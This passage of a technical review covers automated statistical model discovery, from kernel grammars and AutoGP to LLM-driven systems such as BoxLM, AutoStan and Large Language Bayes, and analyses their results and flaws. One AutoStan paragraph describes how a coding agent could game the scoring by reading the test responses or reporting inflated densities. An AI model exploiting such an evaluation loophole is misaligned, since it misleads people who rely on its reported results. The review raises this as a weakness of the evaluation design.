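They counted two columns as related if at least 80% of the sampled programs put them in the same block. On 16 pairs from public datasets, this rule was right for 14, and Pearson correlation with a cut-off of 0.20 was right for 8. The correlation missed all eight pairs with irregular relationships, as expected of a measure of linear association. The two pairs that the programs missed had probabilities of 0.66 and 0.77, and no unrelated pair had a probability above 0.26, so the 50% threshold from the time-series test would have classified all 16 correctly. The probabilities separated related from unrelated pairs, but 16 hand-picked pairs are too few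 to show whether pairs given a probability of 0.8 are related 80% of the time.

Saad and colleagues also tested the table language on artificial datasets from known programs, where they could compare each predicted probability with the true one. The sampled programs had smaller median errors than kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method, on every dataset. The improvement was below a factor of 10 on ten of the 14 datasets listed and above a factor of 100 on three, though Saad and colleagues say it was often several orders of magnitude.

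### AutoGP

The regrowing step is wasteful. To get from LIN to LIN + PER, the chain has to pick the root, discard the fitted linear kernel, and generate LIN again from the grammar along with the new PER term. With the 2019 probabilities, this happens about once in 760 attempts, and the new period and other parameters also have to be good. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023) identified this problem and added a move that embeds an existing kernel, intact, in a larger one. Their sampler also tries several sets of parameters for each new structure. In their example of adding PER to LIN, five sets were enough to make acceptance almost certain.

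Their system, AutoGP, also replaces the single chain with sequential Monte Carlo, in which a population of weighted programs sees the data in batches. It starts with programs drawn from the prior and repeats three operations:

- *Reweight.* Multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to the new batch, given the earlier ones. If two programs start with equal weights and one gives the batch ten times the probability, their weights become 10/11 and 1/11.
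- *Resample.* If a few programs have most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
- *Rejuvenate.* Apply Markov chain moves to every program, so that the copies diverge and adapt to the new data.

The probability of a cycle is now the total weight of the programs that contain PER, as a share of all the weight.

Working in batches saves time because the computing time for each move grows as $n^3$. If each batch doubles the data, all the earlier stages together take a seventh as long as the last one. The sampler can therefore find most of the structure quickly on a short stretch of data and refine it later.

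On eight series, AutoGP and the older Markov chain sampler usually reached similar accuracy, but the older sampler could take 10 to 100 times as long. Greedy search, which the 2019 paper did not compare with sampling, matched AutoGP's accuracy on three series and did worse on five. On two of those five, its errors after 10 and 100 seconds were more than twice AutoGP's after one second.

A larger test used 1,428 monthly economic series from a well-known forecasting competition. AutoGP had the lowest overall error of all the methods, and Saad and colleagues report improvements of more than 14% for point forecasts and more than 6% for interval forecasts. AutoGP took 35 seconds per series on average, compared with 13 for automated ARIMA and 415 for a transformer neural network. However, the accuracy result is weakened by reporting each method's lowest error across ten random seeds. A forecaster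 can't choose the best seed in advance, and choosing it afterwards favours methods whose results vary most between runs.

### Successors, and a cycle the sampler missed

*Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends AutoGP's sampler to classification. Boettner (2025) rebuilt the sampler as *gallifrey* for astronomers, who use Gaussian processes to separate a planet's transit from the star's own variation. The $n^3$ scaling remains the main obstacle there, because space telescopes produce very long series.

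Saad and Walker (2026), in *Probabilistic Seasonality*, applied AutoGP to seasonal adjustment, in which statistical agencies remove the yearly cycle from figures such as employment. They compared AutoGP with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the program most agencies use, on simulated data with a known cycle that grew over time.

With 36 months of data, AutoGP gave negligible probability to a periodic component, although every simulated series had one. The cycle's amplitude had reached only about 23 by month 36, while the noise had a standard deviation of 27. AutoGP's forecasts at that point still had lower errors than X-13's at every horizon beyond the first month, so a model can forecast well while missing a real part of the mechanism. With 72 months of data, AutoGP detected a cycle in about 81% of the simulations. A low probability for a component may therefore only mean that there is too little data to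 detect it.

Some questions about structure have no answer in the data at all. The yearly average of a curve from PER is itself random, with some variance $\nu$, so Saad and Walker can rewrite a growing cycle as

$$\text{LIN}\times\text{PER}=\text{LIN}\times(\text{PER}-\nu)+\nu\,\text{LIN}$$

The left side is a single periodic component, and the right side is a cycle plus a separate linear trend. Both give every monthly dataset the same probability, so monthly data cannot distinguish them. AutoGP's grammar contains only the left side, so the designers' choice of language determines whether this trend counts as part of the cycle.

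On eight real US economic series, AutoGP had lower point-forecast errors than X-13 on six and lower interval errors on seven, though most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically clear. Saad and Walker also used the sampled programs to simulate future data and calculate how much the current seasonal estimate was likely to change, which gave a useful warning during the COVID-19 shock. In the first month of the shock, this measure was above its historical 95th percentile for four of the eight series, and three months later it was above that level for all eight. X-13's largest revisions to its estimates for the shock month came as much as 37 months afterwards.

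## Language models that propose, criticise and revise statistical models

In all the systems described so far, people wrote the modelling language, and the software could propose only models within it. BoxLM, which Li and colleagues presented in 2024, instead has a language model write each candidate as a probabilistic program, so a candidate can be almost anything the inference software can fit. BoxLM also restores the criticism step that kernel search mostly left out, by asking a language model what is wrong with the fitted programs.

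### One round of BoxLM

BoxLM uses a language model in two roles: a proposer that writes programs and a critic that comments on them. Each round has five steps:

1. *Assemble the prompt.* It contains the data (as a table, a plot or both), a description of the dataset and its columns, the code of the best programs so far and the critic's latest advice. The user can add an expert's program as a starting point.
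2. *Sample programs.* The proposer answers the same prompt several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The prompt tells it to describe the data, sketch an approach and state its hypotheses before it writes any code.
3. *Fit and score.* PyMC draws posterior samples for each program. The software then computes a score, usually the leave-one-out version of the held-out log score.
4. *Criticise.* The critic receives the best programs, their scores, the data, and the mean and variance of each program's predictions. It replies in ordinary prose.
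5. *Carry forward.* The top programs and the critic's text go into the next prompt.

In symbols, program $i$ of round $t$ is a draw

$$z_i^t\sim q_{\text{LM}}(\,\cdot\mid z_0,z_1,\dots,z_k,h^{t-1},D)$$

where $z_0$ is the optional expert program, $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the best programs from the previous round, $h^{t-1}$ is the critic's text and $D$ is the data. The distribution $q_{\text{LM}}$ does the job that the grammar did for Saad and colleagues. But BoxLM doesn't correct for the language model's preferences, as their acceptance rule did for the grammar's proposals. It is therefore a search for a good program, with no guarantee of sampling from a posterior over programs.

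*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) reprints versions of the proposer and critic prompts from the code of BoxingGym, a benchmark for automated experiments. The critic has to list discrepancies in a plot of predictions against data, then summarise which modelling strategies worked. It may not suggest collecting more data, so the dataset is fixed, as in Blei's diagram. The proposer's prompt rules out Gaussian processes because the software could not compute their log probabilities correctly.

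The critic has little evidence to work with. Predicted means and variances would reveal the excess variation in the fault record, but not that bad days come in spells. Li and colleagues chose these statistics in advance because their datasets were simple, and left automating the choice to later work.

Many programs also failed before the criticism step. In the experiments on real data, PyMC could fit and score 78% of the programs that GPT-4 wrote from tables and 70% of those it wrote from plots alone. *RefineStat* (2025) addresses this problem by restricting the language model to valid PyMC code during generation and generating a new prior or likelihood when a fitted program fails reliability checks.

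### Six kernels against a greedy search

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues restricted BoxLM to the kernel language of the Automatic Statistician. Like the greedy search, the proposer could add, multiply or replace base kernels, but the proposer chose which changes to try based on a plot. The table gives mean absolute error on held-out data for six time series.

| Series | BoxLM | BoxLM, more base kernels | Greedy kernel search | Spectral mixture | N-BEATS |
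|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Beer | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Heart | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Milk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Wine | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Wool | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

BoxLM had a lower error than greedy search on three series, the same error on one and a higher error on two. This is impressive because the basic version tried only six kernels per run, in two rounds of three proposals. Greedy search ran to a depth of ten and has to fit more than six kernels in its second round alone. Memory may have helped the proposer, though, since the airline series is a standard textbook example.

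A spectral mixture, which needs no search over structures, had the lowest error of the Gaussian process methods on four of the six series. N-BEATS, a neural network, had the lowest error of all the methods on three. So the case for searching over kernels here rests more on readability than on accuracy.

### Matching expert programs

The second experiment let BoxLM write any PyMC program. Li and colleagues took four public datasets that came with programs by human experts:

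- the effect of a coaching course on SAT scores in eight schools;
- the ages and lengths of 27 dugongs (sea cows);
- death rates after heart surgery on babies in twelve hospitals;
- yearly counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003.

BoxLM ran for three rounds, with eight programs per round. Because GPT-4's training data probably included these datasets, Li and colleagues also used the expert's program to simulate a new version of each dataset. In a third version, they kept the simulated numbers but removed the descriptions and column names.

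The scores below are leave-one-out log scores, summed over each dataset instead of averaged. Higher is better, and the expert program's score is in brackets.

| Dataset | Real data | Simulated | Simulated, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools | −30.4 (−30.7) | −18.3 (−18.1) | −16.4 (−18.1) |
| Dugongs | 23.4 (22.5) | 57.4 (50.0) | 55.2 (50.0) |
| Surgery | −38.0 (−40.3) | −38.4 (−39.8) | −63.7 (−39.8) |
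| Falcons | −173.1 (−142.2) | −179.1 (−130.5) | −136.4 (−130.5) |

BoxLM matched the expert in nine of the twelve cases. The criterion for a match was generous, because Li and colleagues counted a difference as real only if it exceeded four standard errors. But the experts' programs are a demanding comparison for the simulated data, since those programs generated it.

The labels helped in one case and hurt in another. Without them, BoxLM regressed one anonymous column of the surgery data on another and missed the hierarchical structure, in which each hospital has its own death rate and the rates come from a common distribution. It did find a hierarchical model for the eight schools without labels, and Li and colleagues credit the criticism step for this.

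BoxLM also used the data to set some of its priors. For the dugongs, it used a standard growth curve that levels off at a maximum length, and gave that length a uniform prior between 0 and 3 because every animal in the dataset was shorter than 3. Each animal therefore influenced the prior that later helped to predict it. The effect is probably small with limits this wide, but it could be large if the loop ranked programs by marginal likelihood, which can be very sensitive to the prior, as the fault record showed. A proposer could then raise the score by tuning priors to the data, without modelling the mechanism any better.

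### Why the falcon model failed

Told that the data were falcon counts, BoxLM chose the logistic curve, a textbook model of population growth:

$$P(t)=\frac{K}{1+\frac{K-P_0}{P_0}e^{-rt}}$$

$P_0$ is the starting population, $r$ the growth rate and $K$ the number of birds the habitat can support. The curve solves the equation $dP/dt=rP(1-P/K)$. If $r$ is positive and the population starts below $K$, the right-hand side stays positive and the population rises towards $K$. If it starts above $K$, it falls towards $K$. The real falcon population declined before it grew, which the curve cannot reproduce with any choice of parameters.

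The difference between −173.1 and −142.2, spread over 40 years of counts, is about 0.77 per count. The expert's program therefore gave a typical count more than twice the probability that BoxLM's program did.

On the simulated counts, removing the labels raised BoxLM's score from −179.1 to −136.4. Without being told that the numbers were bird counts, the proposer fitted a quartic polynomial, which can change direction up to three times. A quartic has no biological meaning and diverges outside the range of the data, but this one followed the counts.

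The misfit should have been easy to criticise, because the critic had both the predicted means and the data, but three rounds did not fix it. In further runs on the real counts, BoxLM scored −164.7 when it worked from tables and −143.5, close to the expert's score, when it worked only from plots. Perhaps a dip is easier to notice in a plot than in a table. But Li and colleagues report one score per condition and no measure of variation between runs, so the gap could also be due to chance.

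All of these results come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. Current language models write far better code, so the failure rates above are weak evidence of what they can do now. But the falcon error came from choosing the wrong textbook model, and a language model that knows more textbooks could still make it.

### A better forecast from the wrong equations

The last BoxLM experiment started from the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey $b$ and predators $c$:

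$$\frac{db}{dt}=\alpha b-\beta bc\qquad\qquad\frac{dc}{dt}=-\gamma c+\delta bc$$

These equations produce cycles that never shrink. Li and colleagues simulated data from a version with $c^{0.95}$ in place of $c$ in the last term. Growth per predator is then $-\gamma+\delta bc^{-0.05}$, which falls slightly as predators increase, so the cycles die down.

BoxLM had to correct the standard equations in four rounds of twelve programs. Bayesian inference is difficult for such equations, so the software fitted the parameters by gradient descent and produced no posterior. All three versions of BoxLM had lower test errors than the standard equations, a neural network and a hybrid of the two. One representative program was

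$$\frac{db}{dt}=\alpha b\left(1-\frac b\kappa\right)-\frac{\beta bc}{1+\psi b}\qquad\qquad\frac{dc}{dt}=-\gamma c+\delta bc-\varepsilon c^2$$

The $\varepsilon c^2$ term is close to the truth because, like the simulation, it makes growth per predator fall as predators increase. The other two corrections limit the prey population (set by $\kappa$) and how fast predators can eat (set by $\psi$), but the simulation used the ordinary prey equation, which has neither limit. A limit on prey also damps the cycles, which may be why the forecasts were good. Unless the fitted $\kappa$ was very large and $\psi$ very small, an ecologist reading this program would infer two effects that were not in the simulation.

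Li and colleagues also tested whether plain-language instructions can steer the search. They gave BoxLM a program containing a neural network and asked for something an ecologist would find interpretable. BoxLM moved the network into the term for a recognised quantity, the time a predator needs to handle each catch. Without that request, it only rescaled the network's corrections.

### AutoStan's single score

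*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) removed most of this machinery. A general coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, works on one file written in Stan, a probabilistic programming language. Dürr used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The agent has a 56-line file of instructions to read the data and the log of earlier attempts, edit the Stan program, run an evaluation script, and then keep or revert the change. A second, shorter file describes the dataset. The agent has to start from a deliberately simple program and give a reason for every change. It stops after three consecutive attempts without improvement, or after 20 in total.

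The score is the negative of the held-out log score, so lower is better. The agent also gets diagnostics from the sampler. *R-hat* compares several independent chains of posterior draws and is close to 1 when they agree. The number of *divergences* is the number of points where the sampler's numerical method breaks down. The *effective sample size* estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the chains do.

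### Fitting a curve with outliers

Dürr's main example has 500 training points and 200 test points. The true curve is $2\sin(1.2x)+0.3x$, with noise that is largest near $x=3$. About 6% of the training points are outliers, shifted by 10 to 15 units, but the test set has none. The agent was told only that the predictor and the response were continuous.

| Attempt | Change | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
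| 0 | Straight line, Gaussian noise | 2.159 | Baseline |
| 1 | Cubic curve, heavy-tailed noise | 1.318 | Yes |
| 2 | Sine wave plus a linear trend | 1.306 | Yes |
| 4–5 | Noise level that varies with $x$ | 1.285 | Yes |
| 7 | Frequency of the wave estimated from data | 1.284 | Yes |
| 8 | Separate component for outliers | 1.264 | Yes |
| 9 | Spread of the outliers fixed at 10 | 1.233 | Yes |
| 10 | Spread of the outliers estimated again | 1.353 | No |
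| 11 | More flexible noise level | 1.226 | Yes |

The remaining attempts brought no improvement, and the run ended after attempt 14. About 90% of the total gain came from the first change, which stopped the outliers from inflating the noise estimate everywhere.

The trouble at attempt 10 came from the outlier component. From attempt 8 onwards, the program was a mixture of two Gaussian components centred on the same curve, one with a spread $\sigma(x)$ that varies along the curve and the other with a constant spread $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The program also estimates the share of points that comes from each. Nothing in the model fixes which component is for the outliers, so if the program has to estimate $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, the two can swap roles, with the "outlier" component describing the ordinary points. Different chains settled on different arrangements, and R-hat rose to 1.52. Fixing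 $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ at 10, a value the agent chose by inspecting the data, prevents the swap. The agent had already done this at attempt 9, and it went back to the fixed value after a new prior at attempt 10 brought the problem back. The worse score was enough to reject attempt 10, but the diagnostic also showed why it failed, so the agent could keep the mixture and change only the part that caused the failure.

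The true process scores 1.144 on the test set, 0.081 better than the final program. Most of that gap is unavoidable. A program that allows for 6% outliers gives an ordinary point only about 94% of the density it would otherwise get, which worsens the score by $-\log 0.94\approx0.06$ per point on a test set without outliers. The agent could not have determined that the test set had no outliers, so its program was within about 0.02 of the best score it could have achieved. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables, scored 1.250. On a smaller version of the problem with 68 training points, TabPFN was slightly ahead of the agent's program (1.120 against 1.124).

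### Adapting to the test set

AutoStan keeps a change after any improvement, however small. At attempt 7, estimating the frequency of the wave improved the score by 0.001 per point, or 0.2 over the whole test set. The new program therefore gave the test data only about 1.2 times the probability that the old one did. The change was right, since the estimated frequency was close to the true value of 1.2. But an equally small gain can come from chance features of the test set, and in two other runs the agent kept changes of that kind.

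In one of them, the data came from 20 groups with different means and identical Gaussian noise. The agent kept a separate noise level for each group, heavy-tailed noise, and tighter priors based on the data. The final program scored 1.401, which beats the true process's 1.404. The true process has the best *expected* score over all possible test sets, but another program can beat it on a particular one by luck. The baseline program had already scored slightly better than the true process, at 1.4036 against 1.4039. As a control, the agent switched back to Gaussian noise, and the score got worse. But it used the same 200 test points, so the control only reproduced the same chance result.

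In the other run, each of 15 groups followed its own straight line. Letting the slopes differ between groups, which was correct, cut the score from 1.818 to 1.309. The agent then added curvature to each group's line, and later replaced it with a kink at $x=0$ where the slope could change. The score fell to 1.274, although the true process has neither curvature nor a kink. This was still worse than the true process's score of 1.263, so even a comparison with the best achievable score would not have revealed the error. The sampler diagnostics did show a problem (282 divergences) when the agent tried to estimate the kink's position, but the simpler kink at $x=0$ stayed in the model.

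Dürr acknowledges both cases as mild overfitting to the test set and suggests cross-validation or changing the test set periodically, which would take more computing. He also argues that people can check for such artefacts because the Stan code is readable. A reader can see from the code that the slope changes at zero, but needs new data to find out whether the change is real. Dürr doesn't report results on a second test set that the loop never used, which would have measured the overfitting directly.

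AutoStan also has a loophole that could let an agent inflate its score. File permissions stop the agent from reading the test data, but the evaluation script passes the test responses to the Stan program, which calculates the log densities that make up the score. An agent could therefore write a program that learns from the test responses or reports inflated densities. The scores in Dürr's experiments stayed close to those of the true processes, which suggests that the agent did neither.

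This kind of loop can still produce real improvements. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same keep-or-revert pattern to software that aligns recordings of Quran recitation with the text. The best agent-built program was about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline people had refined over months, and it replaced that pipeline in the working application. Systems with a critic also face the general problem of how much a loop loses by repeatedly consulting one score.

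### What a critic adds to a score

A score ranks programs that already exist. On the fault record, a loop with only a score could rank the negative binomial program above the Poisson one only after someone had written both. A critic could report that the Poisson program's simulated counts vary too little, which points towards the negative binomial before anyone has tried it.

AutoStan has no separate critic, and Dürr says it needs none, but the agent does some of a critic's work itself. It often computes summaries, looks for outliers or examines the groups before writing any code, and its move to heavy-tailed noise at attempt 1 is what a statistician would do after seeing the outliers. However, the instruction file includes no instruction to run a posterior predictive check. The sampler diagnostics can't replace one, because they show whether the computation worked, not whether the model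 fits.

BoxLM depends on scores more than its description suggests. The scores determine which programs are included in the next prompt, while the critic only gives advice. BoxLM picks the best of 24 programs using the same data throughout, so the chosen program's score may be partly due to luck. The critic can also report a discrepancy that isn't there. Later work, beginning with *CriticAL* (2024), requires the critic to support its claims with statistical tests.

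Neither Li and colleagues, whose BoxLM has a critic, nor Dürr, whose AutoStan lacks one, compared their system with and without a critic. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran a related comparison with *auto-psych*, a system that writes PyMC programs to explain which sequences of coin flips people find more random, and runs online experiments to test the programs. Its critic proposes eight test statistics per round, and a separate agent revises the best program in response to those that show a significant misfit. When Prystawski and colleagues removed this inner loop, the system became notably worse at recovering known models from simulated data. But they removed the revisions along with the criticism, so the result can't show how much the critic contributed.

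The most direct evidence comes from *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026). In its system, Claude Opus 5.5 proposes equations, numerical software fits them, and the results go into the next prompt without a written critique. Yuh and colleagues varied which results were returned. One version returned scores for how well the data supported each equation, along with its parameter estimates. Another returned the residuals, which show where each equation's predictions go wrong. A third returned both, and a fourth returned neither. On simulated problems about enzyme reactions and about forces, the version with both had the lowest final error and the version with neither had the highest. The relative value of scores and residuals differed between the two sets of problems. Information about where a model fails therefore seems to add something to a score,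 and software can supply it without a language model's interpretation.

Yuh and colleagues also tested who should choose the winner. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a pool of twelve equations that included the true one, and compared its choice with the equation that had the highest marginal likelihood. The language model picked the true equation in 79.3% of runs and the marginal likelihood in 84.8%. The overall figures hide a split between the four benchmarks:

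| Benchmark | Language model's choice correct | Highest marginal likelihood correct |
|---|---|---|
| BoxingGym | 18.5% | 63.0% |
| ForceBench | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| NewtonBench | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| ChemBench | 98.9% | 96.7% |

The calculation did much better than the language model where the language model did badly, and somewhat worse where it did well. Like Yuh and colleagues, Murphy leaves the judgement to a calculation. Murphy's system uses the language model only to propose new equations, and does so when the current best equation predicts badly.

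## Weighting many candidate models instead of choosing one

Keeping only the best program ignores uncertainty about which program is best when scores are close. AutoStan, for instance, dropped a program that scored 0.001 per observation worse. Bayesian model averaging instead keeps many programs and averages their answers, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. Saad and colleagues did a version of this by sampling programs, with a grammar as the prior. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, replaced the grammar with a language model.

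### A language model as a prior over programs

The user writes a plain description $t$ of the problem, the data and the quantity $z$ they want to know. If $m$ is a program and $x$ is the data, the joint distribution is

$$p(z,x,m\mid t)=p(m\mid t)\;p(z,x\mid m)$$

The first factor is the probability that the language model writes program $m$ when it reads the description. The second comes from the program itself. Conditioning on the data gives

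$$p(z\mid x,t)=\sum_m p(m\mid x,t)\,p(z\mid x,m),\qquad p(m\mid x,t)\propto p(m\mid t)\,p(x\mid m)$$

Each program's answer counts in proportion to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The programs can have different hidden quantities, as long as they all include $z$.

Nobody can sum over every possible program, and $p(m\mid t)$ is usually unknown too. Some companies don't release these probabilities, and a language model that reasons before it writes can reach the same program by many routes. Domke gets round both problems by sampling $N$ programs and weighting them by marginal likelihood alone:

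$$w_n=\frac{p(x\mid m_n)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(x\mid m_j)}$$

The prior still has an effect, because a program that the language model tends to write will appear many times in the sample, and each copy gets its own weight.

The marginal likelihoods are the hard part. For each program, Domke runs Stan's sampler, fits a Gaussian distribution $q$ to the posterior draws, and then takes $K$ new draws $\theta_k$ from $q$ to compute

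$$\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(\theta_k,x\mid m)}{q(\theta_k)}$$

On average this is no higher than the true log marginal likelihood, and the gap shrinks as $K$ grows.

### Two rain programs by hand

One of Domke's test problems is to forecast the next day's rain from a 22-day record, coded 1 for rain and 0 for none. The record has 2 wet days, then 5 dry, 3 wet, 9 dry and 3 wet. Two of the programs the language model wrote are simple enough to score exactly.

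Program A gives every day the same unknown chance of rain, with a uniform prior. There were 8 wet days and 14 dry ones, so its marginal likelihood is

$$\int_0^1 p^8(1-p)^{14}\,dp=\frac{8!\,14!}{23!}\approx\frac1{7{,}355{,}000}$$

Program B has one chance of rain after a wet day and another after a dry day, both with uniform priors, and gives the first day a probability of ½. Wet days were followed by 5 wet days and 2 dry ones, and dry days by 2 wet and 12 dry:

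$$\frac12\cdot\frac{5!\,2!}{8!}\cdot\frac{2!\,12!}{15!}=\frac1{458{,}640}$$

B makes the record 16 times as probable, so the weights are 0.94 and 0.06. A forecasts rain with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.667. The weighted average is 0.65, while a "flat" average that ignores the data's verdict on the programs gives 0.52. (Domke explains the 0.667 as the share of adjacent days with the same weather, 14 out of 21. In the printed record it is 17 out of 21, and 0.667 is B's estimate for rain after rain, $(5+1)/(7+2)$.)

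The gap in log marginal likelihood here is only 2.8. If two programs differ by $\Delta$, the better one gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A gap of 5 gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007, which is nearly the same as choosing the better program.

### What happened on new problems

Domke invented new problems so that the language model could not have memorised the answers. For most problems, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs, which took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

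| Problem | Programs that ran | Programs with most of the weight | Compared with a flat average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 742 or 960 (the paper gives both) | One | 0.793 against 0.573 |
| Bias of a coin, three descriptions | 848 to 989 | Many | Differs with the description |
| A politician's popularity | 568 | One | No obvious benefit |
| Temperature in five cities | 736 | One | No obvious benefit |
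| Gold along a rod, 30 samples | 192 of 16,384 | Three | Slightly better |
| Gold along a rod, 150 samples | 71 of 16,384 | One | Clearly better |

Weighting helped on the gold problem, where the density of gold varied in waves along the rod. Most of the programs that ran described this pattern poorly, but the flat average gave them all equal weight. With 150 samples, the weighted average was close to the true density. On city temperatures, the 90% intervals from both averages contained 44 of the 50 true values.

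The coin problem tests whether the user's description affects the answer. The data were always 14 heads in 20 flips, but the user described the coin as fresh from the mint, apparently a standard penny, or visibly bent. The final answers differed in the expected direction.

### A fault in the weights

The coin weights are also easy to check by hand, and they look wrong. These are three of the programs for the apparently standard penny, with exact marginal likelihoods calculated from the binomial formula:

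| Prior for the chance of heads | Exact marginal likelihood | Weight per program in the paper | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | About 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, s.d. 0.1 | 0.057 | About 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Beta(60, 60), tightly around 0.5 | 0.043 | Very low | 0.53 |

The normal prior should get 1.2 times the weight of the uniform one, but the paper gives it less than a third of the uniform prior's weight. The likely cause is a missing constant. A normal density with a standard deviation of 0.1 includes the factor $1/(0.1\sqrt{2\pi})\approx4$, and leaving it out gives the paper's reported ratio of 3.3 to 1 in favour of the uniform prior. Stan's usual notation drops such constants because sampling doesn't require them, but computing a marginal likelihood does, because they penalise a prior for being spread too widely.

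The exact figures for the three programs are nearly equal, so the estimate depends mainly on how many copies of each there are. Because programs like the third were the most common, the estimate should be much closer to 0.53 than the paper's estimate is.

The effect grows with the number of random quantities in a program. The winning rain program has 21 noise terms with very wide priors, and omitting their constants would inflate its score by a factor of about $10^{31}$. Its near-total weight and the forecast of 0.793 are therefore poor evidence about rain. The winning popularity program likewise allowed daily swings twice as wide as those in a lower-scoring program. These figures come from the first version of the paper (April 2025), which Domke revised for the NeurIPS conference later that year. The formula for the weights is sound, but an automated pipeline computed it for hundreds of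 programs, and an error of this kind produces no warning.

### When every candidate is wrong

Even correct weights can end up almost entirely on one wrong program. Suppose two programs are both wrong, and one gives the data a log probability that is higher by 0.05 per observation. The gap is 5 after 100 observations and 50 after 1,000, at which point the other program's weight is about $2\times10^{-22}$.

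Bayes' rule is working as intended here. If one of the candidates were true, 1,000 observations would be plenty to identify it. When none is true, the weight still moves towards the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth on average, even if its lead is small and its predictions are poor. A weight of 0.9999 then means only that the other candidates are worse. Statisticians call the case where no candidate is true *M-open*, and it is the normal case when a language model writes the candidate programs from a paragraph of text.

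Stacking chooses the weights differently. It asks which mixture would have predicted each observation best from all the others. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, applied it to Domke's method by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p(x_i\mid x_{-i},m_k)\Big)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(w^{\text{BMA}}\,\|\,w)$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the marginal-likelihood weights $w^{\text{BMA}}$, and a validation set determines its strength $\lambda$. The leave-one-out densities are usually intractable, so Bhide and colleagues substitute a lower bound.

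A small example shows why the two rules disagree. Two programs with no unknown quantities predict 1,000 observations. Program A gives 510 of them a density of 0.4 and the other 490 a density of 0.1, and program B does the reverse. A's log marginal likelihood is higher by $20\log4\approx28$, so model averaging gives A practically all the weight. Stacking without the penalty gives A a weight of 0.52, which forecasts better than A alone. Even equal weights would give every observation a density of 0.25 and an average log score of −1.39, compared with −1.60 for A alone.

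### Spread-out weights, unchanged forecasts

Bhide and colleagues tested this on annual losses from natural hazards in US counties. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs for each hazard. The software fitted them to 20 counties and scored the mixtures on another 10. Higher scores are better.

| Hazard | Model averaging weights | Stacking weights | Averaging score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
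| Hurricane | no. 139: 1.000 | no. 1: 0.759; no. 65: 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | no. 24: 1.000 | no. 24: 0.588; no. 13: 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | no. 83: 0.998 | no. 138: 0.666; no. 83: 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weights, but only over about two programs each time. The forecasts became slightly worse for hurricanes and slightly better for wildfires, and did not change for floods. Bhide and colleagues say that the mixture represents uncertainty better with no loss of accuracy.

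The flood row doesn't support that very well. Program 13 took 41% of the weight, but the score stayed the same to three decimal places. The two programs probably make almost the same predictions, in which case the split represents no extra uncertainty. The score is also very poor. Even if −370 is the total for ten counties, the mixture gave a typical county's loss a density of about $10^{-16}$ per million dollars. No candidate seems to have been remotely adequate for those counties, and reweighting could not fix that.

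### Candidates as particles

Domke's language model writes all its programs before seeing any results. *ModelSMC*, which Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, introduced, lets it learn from earlier attempts while keeping a weighted population. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, the technique behind AutoGP, to scientific simulators written as ordinary code. The standard settings are 50 programs ("particles") and 15 rounds:

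1. *Resample*, as AutoGP does, if a few programs hold most of the weight.
2. *Clone or rewrite.* Keep each program unchanged with probability 0.8. Otherwise the language model rewrites it, after reading up to three of its ancestors and written feedback on each.
3. *Reweight.* Set each program's weight to its marginal likelihood.
4. *Give feedback.* The language model reads the code and the scores, and describes what to fix.

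A run therefore produces about 150 new programs. Most simulators have no formula for the likelihood, so the software runs each one up to several thousand times and estimates the likelihood from the results. In two of the three main experiments, it makes this estimate with TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tables.

### Which part of the probability is exact

Wahl and colleagues prove that the weighted population converges to the true posterior over programs as its size grows. The proof is about an idealised sampler. It needs exact likelihoods, a language model that can produce every program with posterior probability above zero, and known proposal probabilities. The correct weight for a new program is

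$$p(x\mid m_k)\times\frac{p(m_k\mid m_{1:k-1})}{q(m_k\mid m_{1:k-1},\,x,\,\text{feedback})}$$

The fraction compares the probability of writing program $m_k$ under the prior with the probability of writing it after reading the feedback. Saad and colleagues could handle the matching term because they knew their grammar's probabilities. Nobody can compute it for a language model with a long prompt, so ModelSMC leaves it out, as Wahl and colleagues acknowledge. If the feedback makes the language model ten times as likely to add some mechanism, the correct weight would be ten times smaller. Without this correction, the data count twice, once through the feedback and again through the likelihood.

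Cloning adds another distortion. AutoGP uses each batch of data once in its weights, but ModelSMC applies the full likelihood in every round. If one program makes the data twice as probable as another, it should have twice the weight, but after three resamplings in which both survive only as clones, the first program will have about eight times as many copies as the second. The derivation of the weights avoids this only if each new program is independent of the last, and a clone is identical to the last.

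The weights rank the programs sensibly if the likelihood estimates are good, but a weight of 0.9 isn't a 90% probability. Reading the weights as probabilities is better justified in Domke's simpler scheme, because its programs come from the description alone and need no correction.

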